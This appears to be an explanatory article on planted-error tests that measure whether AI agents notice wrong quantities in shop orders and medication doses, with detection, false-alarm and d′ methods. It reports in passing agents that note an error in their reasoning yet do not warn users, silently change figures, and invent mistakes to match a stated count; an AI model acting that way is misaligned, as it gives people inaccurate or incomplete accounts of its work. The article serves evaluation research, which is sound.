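# Testing whether AI agents notice wrong quantities, and comparing the results across model releases

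## What a planted-error test measures

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools such as databases, order forms and e-mail, so that it can carry out a task over several steps. Much of an agent's work depends on numbers that somebody else supplies. Suppose a shop uses an agent to restock its shelves. The manager leaves a note asking the agent to order 4,800 units of a product, but the sales records and stock count, which the agent has open, imply 480. Somebody probably typed an extra zero. The agent may place the order as written, order 480, or stop and ask.

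An injected-error test measures how an agent handles this situation. The evaluator takes a task and establishes the correct quantity, called the reference value (here 480), independently of the model under test. The evaluator then deliberately replaces it with a wrong value, called the injected error, and records both. The agent gets the task without any hint that something is wrong, and the evaluator records what the agent does with the number. The evaluator also needs clean cases, which are tasks of the same kind with no injected error.

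Planting errors is less natural than waiting for them to occur, but much more practical. To use naturally occurring errors, the evaluator would first have to find the wrong values in real records, and would count any they missed as correct. *Facing the Facts* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, describes the same problem in software, where nobody knows how many defects a product contains and developers can only estimate the number from experience. Most real records are also right, so it might take thousands of orders to collect a few dozen wrong ones. An evaluator who plants the errors has the right answers from the start and sets the error rate.

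The drawback is that the evaluator also chooses which errors occur. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a benchmark that feeds false tool results to agents that analyse data, says its question set was built for coverage and does not estimate how often such errors arise naturally. A score from this kind of test therefore gives the chance that the agent catches an error of a certain kind and size, once the error is there. How often such errors reach the agent at work has to be estimated separately.

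Injected errors also have to look ordinary. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, the false result is relevant to the task, has the right format and comes without an error message. It may be an out-of-date summary, a unit conversion error or a figure under the wrong label. The test excludes malformed output, which a simple format check could catch. The benchmark runs each task once with the false result and once without it (the clean run), using the same model, tools and budget. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes the same paired comparison after planting a wrong but validly formatted argument, which is an input to a tool. The comparison is needed because agents also make mistakes of their own. If the agent misreads a column and orders 4,800 units in the clean run as well, the injected error did not cause the wrong order.

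### Two older practices

Software engineers have planted errors for half a century. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the proposal to add known bugs to a program and count how many a reviewer finds. The report compares the method to a wildlife census, in which biologists tag some animals and count how many tagged ones appear in the next catch. In its example, a program has 80 real errors and the evaluator seeds 20 more. The reviewer finds 25 errors, 6 of them seeded. Presumably the reviewer found the same share of real errors as of seeded ones, so the 19 real errors found give an estimated total of 19 × 20 / 6, or about 63 real errors. If 5 of the 25 had been seeded, the estimate would have been exactly 80. That difference of one seeded error changes the estimate by about 17, and small samples can make the results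 of AI agent tests similarly imprecise.

Airports run a similar test on the people who screen bags by X-ray. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rate as 1% to 4% of bags. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in its version of January 2020, the screener must get no sign that a projection is coming. A message appears afterwards if the screener caught the projected threat, missed it, or raised an alarm when nothing was projected. The system must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months. The US aviation regulator planned to use the same kind of record to judge airport security teams, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security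 test?* (2000).

Both practices depend on planted errors being about as hard to find as real ones. Mills's formula explicitly requires this, as the US National Bureau of Standards pointed out in NBS Special Publication 500-75. If some real bugs are too hard for any reviewer to find, the estimate covers only the easier ones.

The evidence from software is mixed. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports on 17 programs written by different programmers to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each ran before failing. Some seeded errors were very hard to detect, as were some of the programs' original errors, which supports the assumption overall. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, and a seeded error occasionally fixed a real one. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet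 Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) gives less favorable evidence. It cites work in which people tended to seed simple faults, and in which the method estimated easy errors well and difficult ones badly. These findings are compatible, because hard errors can be seeded but people mostly seed easy ones without guidance. The software writer McConnell (1997) advised teams to spread seeded errors across all of a product's functions and all levels of severity.

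Buser and colleagues compared airport screeners' scores on projected threats with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The data covered nearly 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real ones. For each standard deviation in the projection score, the odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half. But screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, less than their projection scores would suggest, and the researchers warn against expecting someone with a score of 90% to find 90% of actual threats. They cite an earlier finding that about a third of projected images looked unrealistic to screeners, which may have made some of them easy to spot.

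So planted errors ranked the screeners reasonably well but overstated how well they all performed. The same may well be true for AI agents, though that needs its own evidence, and the equivalent of a covert test is expensive because it requires real work with real errors and right answers that somebody has checked. The airport data also show why scores are hard to compare over time. The average projection score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the stored pictures. As scores neared the maximum, they also distinguished less well between screeners. Reaching the minimum reliability that the researchers wanted took 93 projections per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth.

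### Registering, saying, acting, warning

"The agent caught the error" can mean several things, and an evaluator has to choose which of them to count.

| Outcome | Where the evaluator looks | In the ordering case |
|---|---|---|
| Registering | The model's written reasoning, or its answer to a later question about the figure | The reasoning contains a remark that 4,800 is ten times the usual order |
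| Saying | Any text the agent leaves for others, such as a log or a report | The order log notes an unusually high quantity |
| Acting | The final answer, or the state of the order system | The order goes out for 480, or does not go out |
| Warning | A message to the user, early enough to matter | The manager gets a question before anything goes out |

An agent can manage one of these and fail at the others. It may remark on the odd figure in its reasoning, then order 4,800 units anyway and report that the order is complete. Another agent may order 480 without telling the manager. The right amount then arrives, but the manager never learns that the note was wrong, and the next person to read it may act on it. If the manager did want 4,800, perhaps for a sale that the records do not mention, the silent correction is itself the mistake. A third agent may mention the discrepancy in the last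 line of its report, an hour after the supplier has confirmed the order, which is too late for the warning to be useful.

A score on one outcome doesn't measure the others. The adoption rate, the share of cases in which the injected value reaches the agent's final answer or action, measures only how the agent acts. An agent with an adoption rate of zero may still never tell users about the error. Whether the agent registered the error is the hardest of the four outcomes to establish, because a model's written reasoning may omit some of what influenced its answer, and a later question ("does this quantity look right to you?") can lead the agent to notice an error it had missed.

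An agent can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of long worked solutions in fields from medicine to coding, with expert notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. It was created because studies of AI oversight had mostly tested whether a judge reaches the correct verdict on a solution, and far less often whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the actual flaw. The ordering agent might decline to buy because the supplier's delivery date is too late. It would then avoid ordering the 4,800 units without noticing that the quantity was wrong, and an evaluator who checks only the order system would give it credit. A stricter rule gives credit only if the agent names the quantity as the problem. The same runs can get quite different scores under the two rules, so a score means little unless the evaluator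 states which rule was used.

### Why detection needs a false-alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of injected errors that the model flags, under a stated rule for what counts as a flag. A model that flags every number detects 100% of the errors, so the evaluator also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of clean cases that the model flags.

This readiness to raise an alarm varies widely among human screeners. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) followed 333 cabin baggage screeners for seven months and found that the rate of alarms when no threat image was projected ranged from 0% to 19% across screeners. Someone who raises alarms readily will get more hits without being better at spotting threats. The projection scores in the study by Buser and colleagues don't account for this, because the airport's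 system did not supply usable false-alarm data.

False alarms are also hard to count. When a cabin-baggage screener raises an alarm on a bag with no projected threat image, the alarm may still be correct, because the bag may contain a real knife. Hofer and Schwaninger could avoid this problem in a second group, who screened checked baggage. Their system could show stored images of whole bags, half of them harmless, so an alarm on a harmless bag was certainly false. Evaluators of AI agents face the same problem when they build clean cases from real documents. If a document contains a mistake that nobody planted, a model careful enough to notice it will lose points for flagging it.

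A false-alarm rate matters more when errors are rare. If a model detects 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct values, about 95% of its flags are correct in a test where half the cases contain an injected error. But suppose the model is used where one value in 100 is wrong. Of 10,000 values, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 495 of the 9,900 right ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct.

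Better detection hardly helps here. If a model caught all 100 errors with the same 5% false-alarm rate, only 17% of its flags would be correct. At 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct. A manager who has to read five or six needless queries for every useful one may well stop reading them, and then the detection rate is of little use to the shop.

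To compare two models that differ in both rates, psychologists use a sensitivity index called d′ (say "d-prime"). The picture behind it is simple. Every value that the model checks arouses some degree of suspicion, wrong values more than right ones on average, and the model flags whatever exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and for wrong values, then d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and it stays the same wherever the cut-off lies. The calculation converts each rate to a normal score, z, which is the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies, and takes the difference:

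d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A model with 90% detection and 5% false alarms has z-scores of 1.28 and −1.64, so its d′, the difference between them, is about 2.9. A second model with 95% detection and 30% false alarms has z-scores of 1.64 and −0.52, so its d′ is about 2.2. The second model catches more errors but is worse at telling wrong values from right ones. If the first model lowered its cut-off for flagging a value until it caught 95% of errors, its false-alarm rate would rise to roughly 10%, compared with the second model's 30%.

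Hofer and Schwaninger regard measures of this kind as more valid than the hit rate alone, but the measures have limits. The equal bell curves are an assumption, a rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite normal score, and a d′ measured on tenfold errors gives little information about how well a model detects errors of 10%. The index also doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is. In the example with 10,000 values, the second model finds 5 more of the 100 errors but raises 2,475 more false alarms. That trade-off is plainly bad for a shop but might be reasonable where a missed error could kill a patient, so an evaluator should publish both rates as well as the index.

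## How to build the test, and why the size of the error matters

The shop's records show that the product sells 40 units a day, the supplier takes 9 days to deliver, and the shop wants a safety stock of 120 units in case sales rise or the delivery is late. With nothing left on the shelves, the correct order is 40 × 9 + 120 = 480 units. Suppose that a forecasting tool does this calculation and gives the agent a recommended order, and that the agent can also open the records. The evaluator changes only the recommendation.

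| Recommended order | Error size | Days of sales it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 480 (reference value) | 0% | 12 |
| 504 | 5% | 12.6 |
| 720 | 50% | 18 |
| 4,800 | 900% | 120 |

The tenfold order is a 900% error because it exceeds the correct amount, 480 units, by 4,320. An order of 48 units is also wrong by a factor of ten, but it is only a 90% error. An order that is too small can never be more than 100% off on this scale, so an evaluator who plants errors in both directions should match them by factor, not by percentage.

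### Choices that change the score

An agent may treat the same wrong number differently depending on where it comes from. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on arithmetic problems that came with wrong results. The models adopted the wrong result 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool that ran their own code, 1.8% when the user supplied it in the prompt, and 3.8% when it appeared under a heading for background material. The set-ups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had any tools, so trust may not explain the whole gap. There was no such gap for false web search results, which the models adopted about 75% of the time from the search tool and 77% from the user. Still, an agent that would question 4,800 in a manager's note might accept it from a forecasting tool, so the evaluator should plant the error wherever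 such errors are likely to arise at work.

The evaluator could also alter an input instead of the recommendation. If the recorded daily demand is changed from 40 to 400, the tool will recommend 3,720 units. An agent that repeats the calculation will confirm the wrong order, because it matches the records. The agent could find the mistake only with further data, such as the till receipts. The error in the order can also differ in size from the error in the input. Overstating daily demand by 10% leads to an order of 516, which is only 7.5% too high because the safety stock stays the same.

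Whether the agent has anything to check the number against makes a large difference. Sometimes the right value is elsewhere in the same document. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of a research manuscript reporting a 2.25-fold speed-up. The planted error changes this to 2.5 in the abstract or introduction but leaves the right figure in the results section.

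In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model finds false claims when the data is missing. They took 50 claims from the final report of DiscoveryAgent, their AI research system, falsified 25 of them, and asked another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to find the false ones. With access to the system's code, logs and intermediate results, it achieved an F1 score of 0.965. (F1 combines the share of errors found and the share of flags that are correct, with a maximum of 1.) With only the report, it scored 0.268. Rejecting all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. To score as low as 0.268, GPT-5.6-Sol must have left most of the false claims unflagged. That may have been reasonable, since it could also label a claim "uncertain", and only the label "misrepresented" counted as a flag.

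An altered order must also be a whole number of the supplier's cases. If the supplier ships in cases of 24 and the correct order is 480 units (20 cases), the altered orders could be 504 units (21 cases), 720 (30 cases) or 4,800 (200 cases). An order for 505 units can't be filled with whole cases, so an agent might query it for that reason without noticing that it is 5% too high.

Rounding sets a lower limit on useful error sizes. If "40 units a day" is rounded to the nearest five, true demand could be anywhere from 37.5 to 42.5, and the right order anywhere from about 458 to 502. An order of 504 would be barely wrong. Yang and Wang (2026) had the same difficulty in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. Their test gives models problems about steel beams loaded beyond the point of collapse and disks spinning too fast to stay intact. Most of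 the problems gave figures to four significant digits. When the researchers let the inputs vary within their rounding, every beam load up to 3% over the limit was possible for some values of the inputs. Loads at least 10% over the limit stayed impossible at every combination of extremes they tried. In later problems they told the models to treat the figures as exact, and an evaluator who wants to plant 5% errors in orders should do the same.

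The closest control for a run with a wrong number is a run of the same task with the right number. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that makes this comparison. It runs the agent normally and stores every tool response, then runs the agent again, replaying the stored responses but changing exactly one. The software calls the live tools again only once the agent departs from its earlier course. When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 of their 120 scenarios with the same stored responses, the agents passed and failed exactly as before, so random variation probably explains little of the difference between a normal run and an altered one.

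Another option is to generate clean and altered cases separately by the same procedure, as Yang and Wang did. They also checked whether a model could tell the two kinds apart without doing any mechanics. If it always guessed that the problem with the higher load or speed was the impossible one, it would be right 48% to 57% of the time, which is close to chance. On pairs of problems from their earlier study, a similar guess would have been right at least 94% of the time. Tests of ordering agents could easily have the same flaw. If every planted error makes the order larger, an agent can score well by questioning large orders.

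The prompt also affects the score. If it warns about errors, the test measures what the agent can do when told to be careful, which may differ from what it does without a warning. When Yang and colleagues told models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the adoption rate for wrong calculations fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, and accuracy with correct results stayed at almost 100%. A different instruction, to compare results with what the model already knew, cut the adoption rate for false search results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. The wording that permits a refusal can also change the score. Yang and Wang's ordinary prompt told models to answer "cannot solve" if they could not give a valid answer. When the researchers changed this to cover any problem in which a requested quantity has no valid value, Claude Opus 5 rejected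 10 of 20 impossible beam problems instead of 3, with no false alarms.

The rule for what counts as a flag can affect the results even more than the prompt does. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which two of Alibaba's Qwen models passed on wrong calculations. The models' reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs and contained the right value in 64% to 73%. But across all 14 models in the study, only 4.2% of the answers that passed on a false calculation or search result warned the user. A test that counts remarks in the reasoning would therefore credit the Qwen models with noticing most of these errors, while one that requires a warning to the user would find very few detections.

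Fixed rules about what an agent did are also easier to apply consistently. Mazumder and Lia use such rules to decide whether an agent passes, and use a language model only for descriptive labels, because the language model may report too many failures. The evaluator also needs a rule for runs that end without an answer. Yang and Wang count these as misses, since a model that runs out of time has not rejected anything.

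### Recomputing and judging by plausibility

An agent can catch a wrong order in two ways. It can recompute the order, working out 40 × 9 + 120 from the records and comparing the result with the recommendation, or it can judge whether the number looks plausible for this kind of order. Plausibility is enough to catch the order for 4,800 units, because a shop that usually buys 12 days' worth of stock would rarely want 120. The order for 720 is less clear, since the shop might want 18 days' worth before a holiday. The order for 504 looks normal. If the shop's orders usually vary by 10%, one that is 5% too high is within the usual range, so the agent can catch it only by recomputing.

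Detection by recomputing depends much less on the size of the error. An agent that calculates 480 will see that 504 is wrong, just as it would with 4,800, unless it decides that a difference of 24 units is too small to mention. So the detection rate for 5% errors mostly reflects how often the agent recomputes the quantity, whereas the agent can catch a 900% error without opening the records.

A model may be able to do a calculation and still not use it as a check, so evaluators test the two separately. Yang and colleagues first gave their 14 models the arithmetic problems without a tool, and the models got 85.3% right on average. On problems that a model had solved in at least two of three attempts, the models still adopted the tool's wrong result 33.5% of the time (the override rate). Yang and Wang similarly asked for the collapse load or burst speed in separate questions, to find out whether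 a model that accepted an impossible design could have calculated the limit.

Sometimes an agent can spot a wrong number from a detail beside it, without calculating anything. In one of Mazumder and Lia's scenarios, the user asks for India's current population, and the software replaces the tool's figure of about 1.43 billion with 1.21 billion from the 2011 census. The error is only 15%, and 1.21 billion is a believable population for India, but the tool's response also gives the year. Three of the five agents reported the old figure as current, and the other two gave a recent one.

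To find out whether an agent recomputes an order or judges it only by its size, an evaluator can include clean cases that look wrong. For example, 4,800 units is the right order for a busier shop that sells 520 a day, with the same delivery time and safety stock. An agent that recomputes will question the order only in the first shop, while one that judges only by size will question it in both.

### The detection curve

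Larger errors are less plausible, so the detection rate usually rises with error size. It starts near zero for tiny errors, climbs steeply through the middle and levels off near 100%. Psychologists use S-shaped curves of this kind to describe human perception, such as how reliably people notice that one weight is heavier than another. A common version is the logistic curve:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log10 x − log10 t)))

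Here x is the error size in percent, P(x) is the detection rate at that size, t is the detection threshold and b is the steepness. When x equals t, the part in the inner brackets is zero, and P(x) is 50%. The formula uses logarithms because an increase from 1% to 2% should matter far more than one from 50% to 51%. With b = 4, doubling the error multiplies the odds of detection (the chance of catching the error divided by the chance of missing it) by about 3.3, and making the error ten times larger multiplies them by about 55.

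Suppose, as an invented example, that an older model has a threshold of 10% and a newer one a threshold of 3%, both with b = 4. For an error of 5%, the older model has log10 5 − log10 10 = −0.30. Multiplying by 4 gives −1.2, so its detection rate is 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. The same calculation gives the other values.

| Error size | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
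| 1% (about 485 units) | 2% | 13% | 11 points |
| 5% (504 units) | 23% | 71% | 48 points |
| 50% (720 units) | 94% | 99% | 5 points |
| 900% (4,800 units) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | almost none |

In every row, the newer model matches the older one's detection rate on errors three tenths as large. But an evaluator would report a gain of 48 points by planting only 5% errors, 5 points by planting only 50% errors, and essentially none by planting only tenfold errors. The gain is greatest at an error size of about 5.5%, the geometric mean of the two thresholds (√(3 × 10)), and shrinks for smaller or larger errors. With 20 cases at each size, the 5-point gain at 50% would be a difference of one case.

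Real detection rates rarely start at exactly 0% or reach exactly 100%. A model that flags 5% of clean cases will also flag about 5% of the errors that are too small for it to notice, so the curve needs a floor. It needs a ceiling too, because a model may occasionally overlook even a tenfold error, perhaps by skipping a line. Psychologists call such misses lapses. Two more terms allow for both:

P(x) = g + (1 − g − m) / (1 + exp(−b(log10 x − log10 t)))

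The floor is g, and m is the share of errors that the model misses however large they are. With g = 5% and m = 4%, the older model's detection rate for the 5% error becomes 26% and the newer model's becomes 69%. The threshold t now marks the point halfway between floor and ceiling, which may not be exactly 50%.

Leaving out the ceiling can distort the result. Under the simple curve, the older model has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of missing an order for 4,800 units. If it misses one in a test of 100 orders, a curve with no allowance for lapses has to flatten or shift towards larger errors to fit that miss. The model will then seem less sensitive to moderate errors than it is.

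The ceiling may also be far below 100%. Yang and colleagues altered calculations by a factor of between 1.01 and 2 in one set of runs and between about 2 and 101 in another, and reversed the sign in half the cases. On average, the models they tested adopted 35.5% of the smaller alterations and 24.5% of the larger ones. For Gemini 3.7 Flash the rate fell from 8.3% to 0.7%, but for GPT-5.4 nano it fell only from 60.4% to 54.7%. GPT-5.4 nano probably often uses the tool's result without comparing it to anything, in which case making the error even larger would hardly improve detection.

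The floor can also mislead in the opposite way. Suppose an agent redoes the sum for 30% of orders and judges the rest by plausibility. It will catch roughly 30% of even the smallest errors, which looks like guessing. Clean cases distinguish the two, because an agent that flags orders at random will also flag 30% of the clean ones, while an agent that recomputes them will find that they are right.

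### Finding the threshold

The simplest way to measure a threshold is a fixed grid. The evaluator plants errors of set sizes, such as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, with the same number of cases at each size, and fits the curve to the detection rates. Yang and Wang did something similar with loads and speeds at set distances on either side of the physical limit, from 0.01% upwards. They added more closely spaced steps around the point where one model switched from accepting impossible beams to rejecting them. Grids are easy to run, but they use many cases on sizes where a model catches nearly everything or nearly nothing. If the model catches every error at the smallest size, the evaluator learns only that the threshold is no higher than that size.

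An adaptive staircase uses each answer to choose the next error size. It starts with a large error, then makes the error smaller each time the model flags it and larger each time the model misses it. For example, if the evaluator halves or doubles the error each time, the model might flag errors of 80%, 40% and 20%, miss one of 10%, flag another of 20% and miss another of 10%. The test is now alternating between 10% and 20%, and their geometric mean gives a threshold estimate of about 14%. Smaller steps and more changes of direction would make the estimate more precise.

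This staircase procedure settles at the 50% threshold, the error size that the model is equally likely to flag or miss. To find a higher threshold, the evaluator can reduce the error only after two flags in a row. If the model flags an error with probability p, it flags two in a row with probability p², so the staircase settles where p² is one half, which makes p about 71%.

Staircases need fewer cases than grids, but they suit language models less well than people. The evaluator can send a model all the cases of a grid at once, but in a staircase must wait for each answer before choosing the next case. Every step also needs a new order, because a model that gets the same order twice may just repeat its answer. And because each model follows its own path, two models see different errors and can't be compared case by case. As a compromise, the evaluator can locate the threshold roughly with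 a short staircase and then give every model the same grid around it. Both methods also need clean cases to measure false alarms.

### Faults in the test itself

All of this assumes that the planted errors are really in the test. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a study that went wrong because some of its planted errors were missing. The study was meant to measure how well language models distinguish a faithful answer about a text from a false one, in Turkish and in English. One of the models that wrote the false Turkish answers shared a length limit with the judges, which only had to reply with a letter, so its answers were cut off after five tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One judge, GLM, then chose the right answer in only 64% of the Turkish items from this model, compared with 96% of the English ones.

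GLM was less accurate on items from one writer because that writer's false answers had too little room. The result had seemed reliable because it appeared with 50 items and again with 500. GLM's accuracy also rose to 100% when a different model wrote the false answers, which Ballı took as evidence that the judge had trouble with the first writer. Ballı then read the items and found that about 81% of the false answers began with a cut-off phrase such as "Of course", 12% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. Once the false answers had enough room, GLM's accuracy on the first writer's items rose from 61% to 100%, the same as on the second writer's.

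Ballı calls this a test oracle problem. In software engineering, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. No simple one existed here, because a program can't easily tell a ruined answer from a short one. Altered numbers are easier to check. Ballı wrote a script to change the first number in each of 50 sentences, but made it silently skip 20 of them. A program that compared every sentence with its original immediately found all 20. In an ordering test with the same fault, 40% of the supposedly wrong orders would still be correct. An agent with perfect judgment would then appear to detect only 60% of the wrong orders, and the evaluator might attribute the other 40% to lapses by the agent.

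A comparison of this kind can't show whether the surrounding text still makes sense, which matters when a language model has rewritten it. Ballı therefore recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before calculating any results. Reading 13 items gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item if 30% are faulty, but the same chance requires reading 44 if 10% are faulty.

Another fault is to tell the model how many errors to find. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages from essays by learners of English, each with three to seven mistakes. One prompt overstated the number of mistakes by two, and another understated it by two. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more mistakes with the higher number, close to the full difference of four between the prompts. The two Gemini models reported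 only 0.1 to 0.2 more, but they found too few mistakes with every prompt, so they may not have been any better at resisting the suggestion.

When the prompt didn't state the number of mistakes, GPT-4o found one of the four in a passage. When the prompt stated that there were six, GPT-4o reported the same one and invented five others, including four misplaced spaces. Stating the true number can also distort a score. In a further test with 83 passages, doing so raised the models' average score for reporting the right number of mistakes by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised their score for correcting the right words by only 0.04.

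These were grammatical mistakes in real essays, but the same thing could happen with planted quantities. If the tester tells the agent that one of ten orders is wrong, the agent only has to choose the oddest one, and a random choice will be right 10% of the time. Yang mentions a 2024 competition on mistakes in clinical notes in which the organisers told GPT-4 that each note contained one error or none. Yang advises leaving the expected number out of the prompt and scoring whether the model finds the right errors as well as how many it reports.

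Even with a sound set of errors, a comparison can be unfair if one system gets easier errors than another. Queen and colleagues compared DiscoveryAgent's records with those of two other AI research systems, to see whose false claims the same auditor could find most reliably. Each system had written its own report, so the 25 falsified claims differed between systems. The changes included altered numbers, inflated sample sizes and missing caveats. The auditor found more of the errors in DiscoveryAgent's records, but that might have been because those errors were easier to find.

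The researchers checked this afterwards by having other language models rate the difficulty of each false claim without being told which system it came from. The ratings differed between systems, but among claims with similar ratings, the auditor still did better with DiscoveryAgent's records, which makes the result more credible. However, the researchers didn't rebalance the claims, and one model's difficulty ratings may not reliably predict which claims another model will miss.

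Larger errors alone wouldn't have solved their problem either. In the records of Kosmos, one of the other systems, auditors caught a change from 44.3% to 58.7% in 3 of 6 attempts, and a change from 43% to 34% in 5 of 9. They did no better on the first change, even though it was off by about 33% of the right value and the second by about 21%. In both cases the right value was hard to find in the records.

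With orders, the evaluator can avoid the problem by giving every model the same records and the same altered recommendations. If instead the older model from the worked example got only orders of 720 and the newer one got only orders of 504, the older would catch 94% and the newer 71%, so the newer model would look worse even though it is better.

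## Altered medication doses

The right dose of a drug usually comes from a published limit, so an agent can't recompute it the way it can recompute a shop's order from sales records. It can check a stated dose only against another document or what it learned in training.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested what models do when a document contradicts their memory, and was an early study to vary the size of the error systematically. The researchers took drug pages from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians, and had GPT-4o write questions with answers in milligrams. After a quality check, 249 questions remained. Each model answered first from memory, then again with the relevant passage in the prompt, in which the researchers had multiplied the dose by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10. Five other sets of questions, on subjects such as sports records and place names, brought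 the total to 1,294.

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The reference value was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory.

| Dose in the passage | Factor | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | unaltered | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 | 20 mg |

GPT-4o rejected the tenfold overdose of 300 mg but accepted a dose that was 50% too high. It rejected the 300 mg without knowing the right dose, since its own answer was also wrong.

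Wu and colleagues measured override rates on questions that each model had answered correctly from memory. Across all six sets, the rate was 31.3% for Claude Opus (the early 2024 version), 60.8% for GPT-4o and 62.6% for GPT-3.5. Llama-3 had a lower override rate than GPT-4o, at 52.9%, but kept its correct answer less often (20.8% of the time, compared with 32.7%) because in another 26.3% of cases its answer matched neither its memory nor the passage. *HealthContradict* (2025), a later medical test, avoids this problem by counting every change from a right answer to a wrong one after the model sees a misleading document.

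Models adopted the passage's value less often the further it was from the correct one. The models that did best overall started with a lower adoption rate, and their rate also fell faster as the error grew. Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines to these data rather than the S-shaped detection curve, so they reported a trend but did not estimate a threshold.

Adoption also fell as a model's confidence in its own answer rose, with confidence measured as the probability the model had assigned to the words of that answer. In the question set with the strongest effect, a 10-point rise in probability went with a 4.5-point drop in adoption. This is only partly reassuring, because confidence was a poor guide to correct doses. GPT-4o gave its answers about drugs an average probability of 82%, but only 58% were right.

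A model that ignored documents would do even worse. GPT-4o's accuracy on drug questions rose to 86% with the unaltered passage. Adding four related documents to the prompt cut its override rate across all sets from 58% to 38%, but also lowered its accuracy on drug questions with a correct passage to 82%.

### Newer models and contradicting documents

Those figures describe models from 2024, and newer ones may not be more sceptical. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 general-knowledge questions, such as who directed a certain film, each preceded by a sentence stating a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered first and then read that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Confidence still seems to matter, since all five models accepted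 the false answer less often on well-known subjects than on obscure ones.

These rates can't be compared with ClashEval's to show a decline, because they cover all the questions, including any that a model could not have answered from memory, and because an error such as a wrong film director has no numerical size. The rates also depended heavily on the instructions. Models told to rely only on the document followed it almost every time, while models told to use their own knowledge followed it in 6% to 71% of cases.

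*When Specifications Conflict* (2026) returns to drugs and tests current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Its 166 conflicts come from altered thresholds in US drug labels, such as the level of kidney function at which the dose changes or the minimum age for a child to take the drug. Some alterations make the rule stricter and others make it looser, so a model can't score well by always choosing the stricter version.

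### Prescriptions with deliberate errors

In these experiments a model answers a question about one fact, but a pharmacist checking a prescription has to read a whole case and find whatever is wrong with it. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested models on this task in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, using 91 prescribing errors in 40 fictional patient cases from 16 specialties. The errors, which they adapted from reports at their hospital in Singapore, included wrong dosing, drug interactions, allergies, duplicated treatments and missing drugs. To get credit, a model had to identify the problematic order and propose an acceptable remedy without putting the patient at risk.

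Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the five models in the main comparison and caught 51% of the errors, while Gemini Flash caught 16%. Giving the models the hospital's own drug guidelines helped all of them except Claude.

The researchers measured false alarms only through precision, the share of reported problems that were real. Claude's precision was 0.35. With 91 errors and a detection rate of 51%, that implies roughly two false alarms per patient. Precision also depends on how many errors the evaluator plants, so it can't replace a false-alarm rate measured on cases without errors.

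Six pharmacists then reviewed cases with and without Claude's comments. They caught 61% of the errors with the comments and 46% without, but the differences between pharmacists alone, Claude alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The pharmacists caught fewer dosing errors with the comments (43%) than without (52%). Ong and colleagues suggest that dosing practice varies between hospitals and that Claude's training data may not have included current guidelines. With so few pharmacists, the drop could also be due to chance.

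Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025) included error-free cases, which the Singapore trial lacks, in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 cases about children, 30 without errors and 30 with one error each: 12 wrong doses, 8 wrong frequencies and 10 wrong drugs. Specialists checked the cases before the test, and a model that reported the wrong error got no credit. The English results for three of the four systems follow, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

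| System | Errors detected, of 30 | False alarms, of 30 clean cases | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 29 | 7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 6 | 1.5 |

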